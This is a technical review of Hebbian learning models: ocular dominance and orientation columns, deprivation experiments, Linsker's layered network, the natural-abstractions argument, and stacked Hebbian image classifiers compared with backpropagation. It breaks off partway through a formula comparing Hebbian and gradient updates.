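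Disuse alone can't explain why closing one eye for a few days does so much more damage than closing both. If connections were lost only because they weren't used, closing both eyes would leave a cortex that responds to neither. But a monkey with both eyes closed for its first month had cells that responded briskly to one eye or the other, although few responded to both. Kittens with both eyes closed kept even their binocular cells. Disuse does have some effect, because many cells became sluggish or unresponsive in monkeys whose eyes stayed closed for many months.

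Ray Guillery found a neater way to separate the effects of competition and deprivation. When he closed one of a kitten's eyes, the LGN cells serving that eye shrank, except in the part that represents the edge of the visual field, which only one eye can see. In other kittens with one eye closed, he also destroyed a small patch of retina in the open eye. This removed the competition for the matching part of the closed eye's LGN layer, and the cells there stayed at their normal size while their neighbours shrank, even though both groups had been equally deprived of vision.

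Competition also depends on whether the eyes are active together. Hubel and Wiesel cut an eye muscle in young monkeys so that their eyes pointed in different directions. Most of these animals could see sharply with either eye, but the two images no longer matched, and the cortex lost nearly all its binocular cells.

The deprivation experiments support competition for a limited total weight, but either kind of normalisation can produce the shift towards the open eye. Suppose that closing the right eye halves the amplitude of its activity and that the correlation between the eyes remains 0.4. The rows of the correlation matrix are then (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.25). From equal starting weights, subtractive normalisation gives all the weight to the left eye, while multiplicative normalisation settles at 0.8 for the left eye and 0.2 for the right. Halving both eyes' activity favours neither eye. Normal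 development is harder for the linear multiplicative rule to explain, because cells still segregate even though the two eyes can be equally active and positively correlated.

Halving the closed eye's activity is a simplification. Linden, Heynen and colleagues (2009), in *Thalamic activity that drives visual cortical plasticity*, recorded from the LGN of mice and found that closing an eyelid left the overall firing rate unchanged but made neighbouring cells fire together less often. For a cortical cell with many inputs from each eye, this has a similar effect to halving the activity, because the closed eye's inputs strengthen more slowly when they are less correlated.

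### From one cell to a sheet of columns

A model of a single cell can't explain why cells that favour the same eye form bands. Miller, Keller and Stryker (1989), in *Ocular Dominance Column Development*, modelled a whole sheet of cortical cells with inputs from two sheets of LGN cells, one for each eye. In their simulations each sheet was a 25 × 25 grid. The model has four ingredients:

- **Arbors.** Each LGN cell's branches reach a limited patch of cortex, 7 × 7 cells in the simulations. The function A gives the density of connections at each distance.
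- **Correlations.** Cells in the same eye tend to be active together, more so if they are close. C_same gives this correlation at each distance, and C_opp gives the correlation between cells in opposite eyes.
- **Lateral interactions.** Activity in one cortical cell affects learning in others. The function I is usually positive for near neighbours and negative for cells further away.
- **Limits.** Each cortical cell is subject to subtractive normalisation, with a floor and a ceiling on individual weights.

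Let D(x, a) be the left-eye weight minus the right-eye weight from retinal position a to cortical cell x. Before any weight saturates, the difference changes as

dD(x, a)/dt = A(x − a) Σ I(x − y) [C_same(a − b) − C_opp(a − b)] D(y, b),

where the sum covers every cortical cell y and every retinal position b. Subtractive normalisation doesn't appear in this equation because it takes equal amounts from the left-eye and right-eye connections at each position, leaving the difference between them untouched. It acts on their sum.

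The term in square brackets determines whether a cell becomes monocular. For example, a cell might receive inputs from three neighbouring retinal positions in each eye, with this term equal to 0.6 for inputs from the same position, 0.3 for neighbours and 0.1 for the two ends. The fastest-growing pattern, at a rate of about 1.08, strengthens one eye's inputs at all three positions. A pattern that strengthens the left eye's input at one end and the right eye's at the other grows at only 0.5. So the cell becomes monocular if inputs from the same eye are better correlated than inputs from opposite eyes across the whole width of the arbor.

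The width of the columns depends mainly on I. Consider a ring of 12 cortical cells, each of which affects its own learning with strength 1, helps its immediate neighbours with strength 0.5, and opposes cells three places away with strength 0.5. If every cell favours the same eye, the lateral term multiplies growth by 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A smooth alternation between the eyes that repeats every six cells raises this to 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, because neighbouring cells have similar preferences and cells three places apart have opposite ones. Repeating every 12 cells gives 1.87, and every four cells gives 1. The fastest-growing pattern therefore has bands three cells wide, and doubling the distances over which cells help and oppose each other would double that width.

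If cortical cells only excited one another, this calculation would predict that one eye dominates the whole cortical sheet. Miller, Erwin and Kayser (1999), in *Is the Development of Orientation Selectivity Instructed by Activity?*, point out that limiting the total weight from each input can replace long-range inhibition. Arbor size then sets the column width, because weight from an LGN cell can shift only among the cortical cells its branches reach.

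Miller, Keller and Stryker also simulated closing one eye. The open eye's bands widened if the closure came early, but not if it came after the weights had saturated and become fixed. Saturation gave the simulation a critical period like the one in Wiesel's monkeys, though real critical periods also depend on chemical and developmental changes that the model omits.

### Competition between ON and OFF inputs

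The same equation can produce a different kind of specialisation within a single eye. ON-centre cells in the LGN respond when a small spot in their field of view gets brighter, and OFF-centre cells respond when it gets darker. Simple cells in the cortex receive ON inputs from one strip of the visual field and OFF inputs from a strip beside it, so they respond best to an edge at a particular angle.

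In *A model for the development of simple cell receptive fields*, Miller (1994) showed how competition between ON and OFF cells could create this arrangement. The equation is the same, with "ON" and "OFF" in place of "left" and "right". Miller assumed that an ON cell's activity correlates best with that of other ON cells nearby, but with that of OFF cells further away. The bracketed term is then positive at short distances and negative at longer ones.

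Suppose again that there are three retinal positions, and that the term is 0.6 at the same position, 0.2 between neighbours and −0.4 between the ends. The pattern that strengthens ON inputs everywhere now grows at a rate of about 0.75. The pattern that strengthens ON inputs at one end and OFF inputs at the other grows at 1.0, so the cell becomes a crude edge detector. In two dimensions, a cell will settle on one angle even if the correlations are the same in every direction, and small irregularities in its starting weights help determine which angle.

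Miller's model, using correlations estimated from recordings in adult cat retinas, predicted the average width of the stripes that simple cells prefer in different parts of the visual field, and the predictions agreed with measurements. This is a stronger success than producing cells of roughly the right kind. But the estimates came from adults, and the model works only if the right correlations exist much earlier, before the animal can see.

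In 1998, Gödecke and Chapman tested the model directly by using a drug to block the ON cells in young ferrets' retinas while leaving the OFF responses intact. As the model predicts, cortical cells failed to develop their normal preference for particular angles. But Miller and colleagues note that when the treatment began early enough, the cortex stopped responding altogether, which suggests that the drug might have had other effects. Later treatment avoided this and still prevented the preference from developing.

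The result also fits a rival explanation. *On the Origin of the Functional Architecture of the Cortex* derives preferred angles from the layout of the retina, where ON and OFF cells tend to lie next to each other in pairs. A cortical cell that pools a few nearby inputs will often receive ON signals from one side and OFF signals from the other, without any learning. This model also predicts that blocking one type would disrupt orientation selectivity. *A model for the origin and development of visual orientation selectivity* also starts from the positions of the inputs, and assumes nothing about how their activity is correlated. The ON-block experiment shows that both types of input matter, but not whether their correlations shaped the connections.

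### Activity before the eyes open

Much of this organisation appears before an animal has useful vision. In newborn monkeys, the two eyes' connections in layer 4 overlap heavily, with only faint bands. The connections separate by four to six weeks of age, and Wiesel reports that this happened even in an animal raised in the dark. Crair, Gillespie and Stryker found maps for both eye preference and angle in cats by two weeks of age, and seeing patterns made no difference to these maps until almost three weeks (*The Role of Visual Experience in the Development of Columns*).

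A Hebbian model can still apply because the young visual system generates its own correlated activity. *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* describes bursts of firing, called retinal waves, that spread across the developing retina roughly once a minute in animals from chicks and turtles to cats and ferrets. Neighbouring retinal cells fire in the same wave, so their activity carries information about which cells are close together. *Transient Period of Correlated Bursting Activity during Development of the Mammalian Retina* (Wong, Meister and Shatz, 1993) reports these waves in newborn ferrets during the period when connections in the LGN change.

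Blocking retinal waves in only one eye gives the clearest evidence of competition. *Competition in retinogeniculate patterning driven by spontaneous activity* reports that, in ferrets, the active eye's connections spread into LGN territory that normally belongs to the silenced eye, whose connections shrank. This matches Wiesel and Hubel's result, but at an earlier stage of the pathway and without vision.

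It has been harder to settle whether the pattern of the waves matters, or only the amount of activity. The 2026 review *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* treats the waves as teaching signals, and reports that disrupting them makes the map from LGN to cortex less precise. But in *Eye-specific retinogeniculate segregation proceeds normally following disruption of patterned spontaneous retinal activity*, Speer, Sun and colleagues (2014) killed many of the retinal cells that help to generate the waves in young ferrets, and the two eyes' connections still separated into their usual LGN layers. Drugs and mutations that disturb the waves by interfering with acetylcholine signalling do disrupt these layers. Perhaps those treatments change something else that matters, or enough of the pattern survived in Speer's animals.

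### Columns in ferrets without eyes

Two older experiments on the cortex had seemed decisive. Stryker and Harris (1986) blocked all retinal activity in kittens, and no columns formed. Stryker and Strickland (1984) replaced the natural signals with artificial stimulation of the two optic nerves. Cells segregated when the nerves fired at different times but not when they fired together, as a correlation-based model requires.

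Justin Crowley and Lawrence Katz then challenged the idea that activity creates the columns. They removed both eyes from very young ferrets and later injected tracer into the LGN. The labelled connections still formed separate patches in the cortex. In a second set of experiments, published in 2000, they found columns within a week of the LGN's connections reaching layer 4, and removing one eye did not alter them. Katz concluded that "the brain is not a blank slate", the Duke Chronicle reported in *Researchers find ferrets neural wiring partially inborn* (2001). Crowley and Katz proposed that molecular signals guide each eye's connections to the right place. According to *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, they held that activity then maintains the columns and can modify them during the critical period.

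Their findings exposed a weakness in the earlier work, which had disturbed retinal activity only after columns had begun to form. But removing the eyes leaves some patterned activity, because the LGN and cortex generate their own. It is also difficult to confirm that a patch belongs to one eye when the animal has no eyes. Ferret cortex has separate ON and OFF patches, and the tracer could have labelled those instead.

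Huberman, Speer and Chapman (2006), in *Spontaneous Retinal Activity Mediates Development of Ocular Dominance Columns*, answered the timing problem by intervening earlier. They used a drug to disrupt the waves in both eyes of newborn ferrets, before columns would normally appear, and the columns failed to develop properly. Oddly, distorting retinal activity did more harm than removing the eyes. Abnormal signals may disorganise connections that other cues could have arranged on their own. In a later review, Huberman (2007) gave guidance molecules a major role in the overall layout of the eyes' maps, but concluded that the activity-based account of columns had gained new support.

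Nobody has yet identified the molecules that Crowley and Katz's account needs for the columns themselves. Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025), in *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex*, explain that this work has slowed partly because it relied on cats and ferrets, whose genes are hard to manipulate. Their own experiments may help, because they found column-like clusters in mice, which most researchers thought had no such columns. They recorded thousands of cells in each of nine mice, and the cells in these clusters preferred the eye on the same side of the head. The clusters averaged about 160 micrometres across and extended through several layers of the cortex.

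The mouse clusters are much smaller and less uniform than a monkey's columns, and on average their cells respond almost equally to both eyes. One recent model, in which incoming connections are sorted by their activity, predicts that eye preference should be related to the map of the visual field. Goltstein and colleagues couldn't find that relationship. They still think sorting by activity probably contributes, but guidance molecules may act instead of it or alongside it. Researchers can test both explanations in mice by altering genes.

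### Whether the early correlations are the right ones

For columns to form, the models require activity that is better correlated within each eye's inputs than between the two eyes' inputs. Weliky and Katz recorded from the LGN of ferrets shortly before the animals' eyes opened, and *A Reaction-Diffusion Model to Capture Disparity Selectivity in Primary Visual Cortex* summarises the results. Among cells receiving input from the same eye, correlations were high between cells of the same type and weak between ON and OFF cells. Correlations between cells receiving input from different eyes were weak but still significant.

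This is broadly what the column model requires, and the positive correlation between the eyes counts against the linear multiplicative rule. But the ferrets were 24 to 27 days old, past the age at which Crowley and Katz found columns, so the measurement gives little evidence of how those columns began. The correlations between the eyes also depended on feedback from the cortex, which may change as the cortex develops.

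Part of the prediction holds for ON and OFF inputs. Lee, Eglen and Wong (2002) recorded from neighbouring pairs of retinal cells in young ferrets and found that activity was most correlated between cells of the same type. With the recorded patterns as input, their Hebbian model separated ON from OFF connections in the LGN, provided that the connections competed. In mice, ON cells fire about a second before OFF cells within a wave, according to *Burst-Time-Dependent Plasticity Robustly Guides ON/OFF Segregation in the Lateral Geniculate Nucleus*.

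Miller's model also requires the relationship to reverse at longer distances, so that an ON cell is better correlated with distant OFF cells than with distant ON cells. When Miller and colleagues wrote in 1999, nobody had measured this in a developing LGN, although a salamander retina had shown such a pattern. Ohshiro and Weliky (2006) looked for the reversal in the developing LGN of ferrets and found that the correlations declined with distance but did not reverse.

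This is evidence against the model in its original form. If ON inputs are better correlated with other ON inputs at every distance, the model should produce cells that receive only ON or only OFF inputs, just as it produced cells that receive input from only one eye. Ferrets may be a poor test, though. In layer 4 of their cortex, ON and OFF inputs form separate patches, and only about 40 per cent of cells ever prefer a particular angle, compared with most layer 4 cells in cats. The measured correlations could hold in ferrets but not in cats, where Miller's model has its best quantitative success and where recording at the right age is much harder.

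### How real synapses share a limited total

If synapses, the connections between nerve cells, follow a subtractive rule, their total strength on each cell should stay constant, and the amount subtracted to keep it constant should be the same for strong and weak synapses.

The assumption that a cell's total synaptic weight stays constant has good support in at least one kind of cell. Royer and Paré (2003), in *Conservation of total synaptic weight through balanced synaptic depression and potentiation*, studied cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. When they strengthened one group of a cell's inputs by stimulating them, inputs elsewhere on the cell weakened. When they weakened a group, the others strengthened, and in both cases the total changed little. Drugs that stopped calcium from leaving the cell's internal stores abolished the compensating changes but not the original ones,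 so the balance seems to depend on a separate mechanism, much as normalisation is separate from Hebbian growth in the models. But the experiment does not show whether the weakened inputs each lost the same amount or lost in proportion to their strength.

A better-known process looks multiplicative. In *Activity-dependent scaling of quantal amplitude in neocortical neurons*, Turrigiano, Leslie and colleagues (1998) silenced rat cortical cells in a dish for two days, and the cells' synapses grew stronger. Raising the cells' activity for the same period weakened the synapses. Strong and weak synapses appeared to change by the same factor. Hanes, Koesters and colleagues (2020) questioned this in *Divergent synaptic scaling of miniature EPSCs following activity blockade in dissociated neuronal cultures*, because the factor varied with the size of the synaptic response.

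Even if scaling were perfectly multiplicative, it would differ somewhat from the multiplicative normalisation in the models. Scaling adjusts synapses to keep a cell's activity near a target, whereas the models' normalisation holds total synaptic strength fixed. Scaling also takes hours or days, while Hebbian changes can occur within minutes. A fast process could therefore make a cell's inputs compete while a slow one keeps its firing rate from drifting, so evidence for scaling does not rule out subtraction.

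Much of the competition also seems to happen locally, among synapses on the same stretch of dendrite, the branch on which a cell receives its inputs. In *Heterosynaptic structural plasticity on local dendritic segments of hippocampal CA1 neurons* (2015), Oh, Parajuli and Zito stimulated a small cluster of synapses, and an unstimulated synapse among them shrank. In *Locally coordinated synaptic plasticity of visual cortex neurons in vivo* (2018), El-Boustani, Ip and colleagues worked with living mice, repeatedly activating a cell in the visual cortex while showing the mouse a stimulus in a chosen place. Synapses that responded to that place strengthened, and neighbouring ones weakened.

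If total synaptic strength were fixed separately for each branch, rather than for the whole cell, one branch could keep left-eye inputs and another right-eye inputs. The synapses would then be segregated by eye, but the cell would remain binocular. For the cell to become monocular, either the fixed total must apply across all its branches, or the branches must influence one another, for example through the firing of the whole cell.

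Growth may not follow a single rule across the cell either. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, tracked synapses in the motor cortex of mice as they learned a movement. On the dendrites near the cell body, synapses strengthened when their activity coincided with the cell's own firing, as Hebb proposed. On the branches that reach towards the brain's surface, strengthening depended on whether neighbouring synapses were active together.

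Activity-dependent competition between inputs is therefore well established, although molecular cues may lay out some of the columns before it begins. Some cells also keep their total input strength roughly constant. But none of these experiments shows that a cell reduces the strength of every synapse by the same amount, so exact subtraction remains a modelling choice.

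## How structure passes between layers in stacked Hebbian networks

Each stage of the visual system learns from the activity of the stage before it. A linear Hebbian layer learns only from the correlations among its inputs, so the structure it can pass to the next layer depends on how it changes those correlations.

### The correlations a layer passes on

Write the weights of all the units in a layer as one matrix, W, with a row for each unit. The layer's outputs are then y = Wx. The next layer sees the correlations among these outputs, which are

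C′ = average of yyᵀ = average of Wx(Wx)ᵀ = WCWᵀ,

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. The entry of C′ in row i and column j is the average product of the outputs of units i and j. The formula is exact for linear units whose weights have settled.

Suppose five inputs in a row carry independent noise, each with an average square of 1. Three units each add up three neighbouring inputs: the first takes inputs 1 to 3, the second 2 to 4 and the third 3 to 5. The rows of C′ are then (3, 2, 1), (2, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 3). The inputs are uncorrelated, so the correlations between outputs come entirely from the overlap in the wiring, with neighbouring units sharing two inputs and the first and third sharing one.

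A layer can also destroy structure. In the two-eye example, the inputs have a correlation of 0.4. If subtractive normalisation has produced some cells with weights (1, 0) and others with (0, 1), their outputs have the same correlations as the inputs, and the next layer can segregate them again. Multiplicative normalisation gives every cell the weights (0.5, 0.5). Every entry of C′ is then 0.7, all the outputs are identical, and no later layer can separate the two eyes' signals.

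### When every unit learns the same pattern

As in the binocular layer, units that receive the same inputs under a linear rule with a multiplicative limit all settle on the same principal eigenvector of C. If its eigenvalue is λ₁ and each unit's weight vector has length 1, every entry of C′ equals λ₁, or −λ₁ for two units whose weights have opposite signs. Apart from sign, every input to the next layer then carries the same signal. Subtractive normalisation in that layer can't help, because the weights on identical inputs grow at the same rate and none gains at another's expense.

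Making the units as different as possible does not solve the problem either. If each unit finds a different eigenvector, the outputs are uncorrelated, and C′ has the eigenvalues along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A unit in the next layer that finds the leading eigenvector of C′ copies the input with the largest variance. If the outputs all have equal variance, no pattern grows faster than any other in the next layer.

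Another limit of linear layers is that stacking them can't add a new kind of response. Two in sequence compute W₂W₁x, and W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so one layer could in principle give the same responses. Depth can still change which receptive fields Hebbian learning finds, because each layer changes the correlations in the next layer's input.

Limited arbors are one way to keep units from all learning the common pattern. If each unit connects to a different patch of the layer below, it has its own correlation matrix and leading eigenvector, and the overlap between patches creates new correlations.

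Units can also inhibit one another. Sanger's rule, an extension of Oja's, changes the weights wᵢ of unit i by

Δwᵢ = ηyᵢ(x − y₁w₁ − y₂w₂ − … − yᵢwᵢ).

The first unit learns by Oja's rule, the second learns from what the first leaves unexplained, and so on. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* rejects this scheme as a model of the brain because updating each connection requires the weights of other units. Competitive learning is simpler. Only the most active unit learns from each input, so different units specialise in different inputs.

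The remaining way for a later layer to find new structure is through nonlinearity. If two linear units have opposite weights, one output is always the negative of the other, so the second unit adds nothing. If each unit instead replaces negative values with zero, one outputs how far the weighted sum is above zero and the other how far it is below. A unit that adds these two outputs gives the absolute value of the sum, which no stack of linear layers can compute. The formula WCWᵀ then no longer gives the output correlations exactly, so the next layer may find patterns that do not appear in the input correlations C.

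In *A Network of Biologically Inspired Rectified Spectral Units (ReSUs) Learns Hierarchical Features*, Qin, Pughe-Sanford and colleagues combine this kind of rectification with prediction over time. Their units learn which aspects of an input's recent past best predict its near future. After training on moving natural images, the second layer responded more strongly to one direction of motion than to others, as certain cells in the fruit fly do. Qin and colleagues turned to prediction partly because earlier attempts to stack Hebbian layers had not produced richer features at each level.

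### Linsker's layered network

In 1986, Ralph Linsker of IBM showed that a stack of linear Hebbian layers could develop cells like those in the visual system, starting from random noise. The simulations used no images or labels and, at first, no connections within a layer. The result depended mainly on each cell having a limited arbor, which meant that it drew most of its inputs from the nearest part of the layer below.

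The weights followed the equation

dwᵢ/dt = k₁ + Σⱼ(Qᵢⱼ + k₂)wⱼ,

where Q is the covariance matrix of the inputs and each weight has a floor and a ceiling. The constant k₁ pushes every weight up or down by the same amount, and k₂ adds a push in proportion to the total weight.

Davey, Grayden and Burkitt (2022), in *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity*, analyse the first three layers, A, B and C. Cells in layer A fire randomly and independently. Linsker chose constants that drove all the weights from A to B to their maximum, so each B cell summed the random activity in its patch of A. As in the five-input example, B cells with overlapping patches became correlated. Davey and colleagues show that this correlation falls with distance along a bell curve whose width depends on the size of the arbor. Learning between B and C began only after these weights had settled. For this stage, the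 constants held the average weight steady, so some weights went to the maximum and others to the minimum.

The cells in layer C developed centre-surround receptive fields. Inputs from the middle of the patch excited the cell and those from the surrounding ring inhibited it, or the reverse, much as in the ON-centre and OFF-centre cells of the retina and LGN. *Perceptual Neural Organization* (Linsker, 1990) reports that when a layer of centre-surround cells fed a further layer, each cell there came to respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Adding weak lateral connections gave neighbouring cells similar preferred angles, which produced orientation columns.

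### Why centre-surround and oriented cells appear

MacKay and Miller, who later proved the theorems about subtractive normalisation, explained this in *Analysis of Linsker's Simulations of Hebbian Rules*. They calculated the modes, or weight patterns, that compete to develop in a layer C cell. With k₁ and k₂ at zero, the fastest-growing pattern has weights of a single sign, largest in the middle, and a growth rate of 2.26 in arbitrary units. Next are a two-lobed pattern, positive on one side and negative on the other, at 1.0, and the centre-surround pattern at 0.41.

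The three noise-summing units show the same order on a small scale. For the matrix with rows (3, 2, 1), (2, 3, 2) and (1, 2, 3), the single-sign pattern grows at a rate of about 6.4, the two-lobed pattern at 2 and the centre-surround pattern at about 0.6. Because the single-sign pattern grows fastest, the Hebbian rule on its own would make the next layer sum its inputs again.

Linsker avoided this by making k₂ negative, which penalises any growth in total weight. At Linsker's value of −3, the single-signed pattern's growth rate falls to −17.8. The two-lobed pattern's weights sum to zero, so it keeps its rate of 1.0, while the centre-surround pattern now grows at 0.66. The penalty holds the total close to k₁/|k₂|, so a large negative k₂ acts much like subtractive normalisation.

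The two-lobed pattern now grows fastest, and it dominates if k₁ is close to zero. The centre-surround pattern dominates only when k₁ gives it a large enough early advantage. A larger k₁ raises the fixed total weight, which strengthens the constant push towards the inputs best correlated with the rest. In the small example, the covariances of the three inputs add up to 6, 7 and 6, so the push is towards the middle one. But if k₁ is too large, nearly all the weights have to be positive and the inhibitory ring disappears. Centre-surround cells therefore appear only for intermediate values of k₁, with two-lobed cells below that range and purely excitatory cells above it.

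This analysis assumes that the pattern forms before the weights reach their bounds and that saturation then preserves it. It also makes the sequence of layers less mysterious, because a different k₁ would have produced crude edge detectors in layer C, without a centre-surround stage.

The centre-surround stage makes edge detectors easier to obtain. Suppose each unit in a row has weights (−1, 1, 2, 1, −1) on five neighbouring noise inputs, and each unit's patch is one input further along than the last. Each unit's output has variance 8, covariance 2 with its neighbour's output, and covariance −3 with the output two places away. In a cell that receives input from three adjacent units, the two-lobed pattern of an edge detector grows at a rate of 11 and the single-signed pattern at 9.7. The edge detector develops under the plain Hebbian rule, with no penalty on total weight, because the layer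 below makes outputs two places apart negatively correlated. In two dimensions, as in Miller's model of simple cells, chance differences in the starting weights help determine which angle each cell prefers.

Irregularities in an early layer can influence which orientation cells in a later layer come to prefer. When Davey and colleagues made the density of cells in the first layer vary with distance from its centre, cells in the third layer tended to prefer lines pointing towards the centre. Cells in the visual cortex show a similar bias.

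MacKay and Miller doubted that the model was realistic, because the interesting cells depended on connections that could be negative as well as positive, and on constants that fixed the final proportions of the two. In earlier simulations, mentioned in the 1990 review, Linsker had found orientation selectivity even when all the connections from the centre-surround layer were excitatory. According to the review, how the centre-surround cells arose makes no difference to the later stage. In a real eye, the wiring of the retina could produce them without Hebbian learning.

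### The argument for Hebbian natural abstractions

Linsker's network shows that wiring can create structure when the inputs have none. The "Hebbian natural abstractions" argument is that when inputs already reflect the structure of the world, Hebbian learners will all extract the same part of that structure.

The argument starts from a Hebbian rule with a constant rate of decay, ρ:

dw/dt = Cw − ρw

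Setting the change to zero gives ρw = Cw, so the weights settle on an eigenvector of C, normally the leading one. The leading eigenvector is the first principal component of the inputs, the direction along which they vary most. A cell with these weights reduces its many inputs to the single number that keeps as much of their variance as possible. If brains use similar rules and develop in the same world, they should form similar summaries, which would explain shared concepts such as "tree".

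The principal component can fairly be called a summary of a cell's inputs. Linsker points out that estimating the inputs from the output alone gives a smaller average error for a cell that computes this component than for any other linear cell. Under certain conditions, its output also carries the most information about the inputs. But the direction of greatest variance need not be the most useful for predicting what happens next or for telling objects apart. Changes in lighting, for example, can alter every pixel of a photograph without altering what it shows.

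The inference from the learning rule to the settled state is weaker, because decay at a constant rate ρ balances growth in a linear unit only if ρ exactly equals the leading eigenvalue. In the two-eye cell with a correlation of 0.4, that eigenvalue is 1.4, so if ρ is 1, the common mode grows indefinitely at a rate of 0.4.

Oja's rule stabilises the length of the weight vector because its decay strengthens with the unit's activity, as Deng, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Rethinking Hebbian Principle* (2025). If the weights lie along the leading eigenvector, with eigenvalue λ₁, and have length r, they grow at rate λ₁ and decay at an average rate of λ₁r². These rates balance when r is 1, whatever the value of λ₁.

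The argument also applies to connections between cells in the same layer, where constant decay is enough to stabilise the weights. This assumes that input from the layer below largely determines the cells' activity. Growth then doesn't depend on the lateral weights, so each weight settles at the correlation between the two cells divided by ρ.

Even with a stable rule, the argument leads to the wrong prediction about which kind of cell forms in the visual system. Both kinds of decay act like a multiplicative limit, so they produce graded receptive fields. A cell with positively correlated inputs from the two eyes would therefore stay binocular, whereas a subtractive limit would make it monocular. Two learners with the same experience can thus form different features if they limit their weights differently.

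The argument also does not explain how a brain acquires more than one concept from the same inputs. Without inhibition between cells, or some other source of variety, every cell learns the same principal component, and the next layer has almost no structure to learn from.

Convergence between learners is also fragile when two eigenvalues are close. For example, if two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 1.05 and 1.00, the leading eigenvector puts all its weight on the first input. It puts all its weight on the second for a learner whose inputs happen to have variances of 1.00 and 1.05. The two learners' cells therefore respond to different inputs despite nearly identical data, though a layer that learned several components would represent both inputs in either case. This makes the argument most convincing for strong regularities whose eigenvalues are well above the rest.

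### Deep Hebbian networks on image tasks

Researchers use image classification to test whether Hebbian layers can build useful features on top of one another. The usual benchmark, CIFAR-10, contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. In most of these experiments, the hidden layers learn one after another without labels, and a final classifier then learns from labels on their features. The networks are convolutional, so each unit has a limited arbor and applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

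Simple stacked Hebbian networks get worse with depth. Miconi trained three layers in which only the most active unit at each position responded and learned. A classifier was about 50 per cent accurate when reading the first layer, 45 per cent when reading the second and 34.5 per cent when reading the third. The higher layers contained blurry blobs and larger edge detectors built from smaller ones, so they held much the same information as the first layer at a coarser resolution.

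Two changes reversed the decline. Miconi randomly removed 99 per cent of the connections into the higher layers, which gave their units different inputs. Miconi also let more units respond by subtracting the average activity at each position from every unit and setting negative results to zero. Accuracy then rose from 58.6 per cent at the first layer to 64.6 per cent at the third. But much of the gain came from the architecture, since the same network with random, untrained weights reached 56.3 per cent.

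Subtracting the average activity resembles subtractive normalisation, but it acts across the outputs of different units rather than across the weights into one unit. Before rectification sets negative values to zero, the subtraction replaces the correlations passed to the next layer, WCWᵀ, with PWCWᵀP, where P is the projection that removes the average across units. Because this removes the activity common to all the units, the next layer can learn only from their differences.

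In *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) used the same subtraction in SoftHebb, long the leading method of this type. All the units in a SoftHebb layer learn from each input, and the most active learn most. The rule reverses the direction of learning for every unit except the most active one, which makes the others less likely to learn the same pattern. A SoftHebb network with three hidden layers reached 80.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.0 per cent for the same network trained by backpropagation. Units in its deeper layers responded to larger and more complex parts of images.

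SoftHebb outperformed backpropagation on STL-10, a dataset with few labelled images, by 76.2 per cent to 74.5. It had the advantage of learning from unlabelled images, while backpropagation used only the labelled ones. But SoftHebb's accuracy improved with depth only if each layer was much wider than the last, and the standard version quadrupled the number of units from one layer to the next. On ImageNet, a far harder dataset with a thousand classes, it reached only 27.3 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for random weights.

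Later work that uses no labels in the hidden layers has raised these scores only slightly. Deng and colleagues reached 81.1 per cent on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet they reached 40.3 per cent, compared with 34.1 per cent for SoftHebb on the same network. Their method derives from Oja's rule, but trains each layer by gradient descent on a local loss that preserves the similarities between images. *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a tie with backpropagation, at 75.2 per cent each after 20 rounds of training. This is weak evidence of the best either method can do, since backpropagation has reached 84 per cent or more on similar three-layer networks.

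In *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a Hebbian rule to set the size of each weight change and backpropagation to set only its direction, up or down. Adding this error signal, which purely Hebbian learning lacks, closed most of the gap with backpropagation on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

| Method for the hidden layers | Information from the task | CIFAR-10 | Backpropagation, same network | ImageNet | Backpropagation, same network |
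|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftHebb, reported by Journé and colleagues | None | 80.3% | 84.0% | 27.3% | Not run |
| SoftHebb, reported by Hua and colleagues | None | 80.4% | 87.0% | 26.1% | 58.8% |
| Only the most active units learn, *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* | None | 75.2% | 75.2% | Not run | Not run |
| Hebbian size with gradient direction, Hua and colleagues | Direction of every weight change | 86.4% | 87.0% | 53.7% | 58.8% |

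In *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks*, Loverich (2026) uses labels to guide learning in every layer without passing error signals back between layers. The method assigns every unit in every layer to a class. When the network misclassifies an image, or gets it right by too small a margin, units of the correct class learn by the Hebbian rule and those of the strongest wrong class learn by its reverse. All the layers train together without gradients, and the network classifies an image directly from its units' activities, with no separate classifier.

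*Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) reports a local Hebbian rule that matches backpropagation on small, fully connected networks. The match holds when the connections back from the output mirror the forward ones, so earlier layers receive much the same information as in backpropagation.

Methods without such guidance still perform poorly in deep networks and on hard datasets. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026), which trains layers with local losses, reaches 25.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, about two points below SoftHebb. In *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026), which tests networks on sound and video, adding layers generally lowered the accuracy of the sparse, biologically constrained rules. Deng and colleagues also found that each extra layer helped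 less than the one before, and suggest that noise builds up because a purely local rule has no signal indicating what to discard.

When Deng and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild images from SoftHebb's features, the colour was often missing. Once an early layer has dropped information such as colour, later layers can't recover it, and purely local learning, unlike backpropagation, gives them no way to influence what the early layer keeps.

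The size of each weight change also matters. When Hua and colleagues kept the gradient's direction but made every weight change the same size, accuracy fell from 86.4 to 81.0 per cent on the three-layer network and from 86.7 to 63.2 per cent on a 20-layer network. Equal steps are a crude alternative, and Hua and colleagues tested them without the usual refinements, but the sizes set by the Hebbian rule were clearly useful once backpropagation had supplied the direction.

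## The gradient update compared term by term with the Hebbian update

The most accurate of the Hebbian image classifiers, by Hua and colleagues, took the size of each weight change from a Hebbian rule and its direction from backpropagation. The two methods combine easily because their updates have almost the same formula. For the weight from input i to a unit with output y and error signal δ, they are

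Hebbian: Δwᵢ = η y xᵢ

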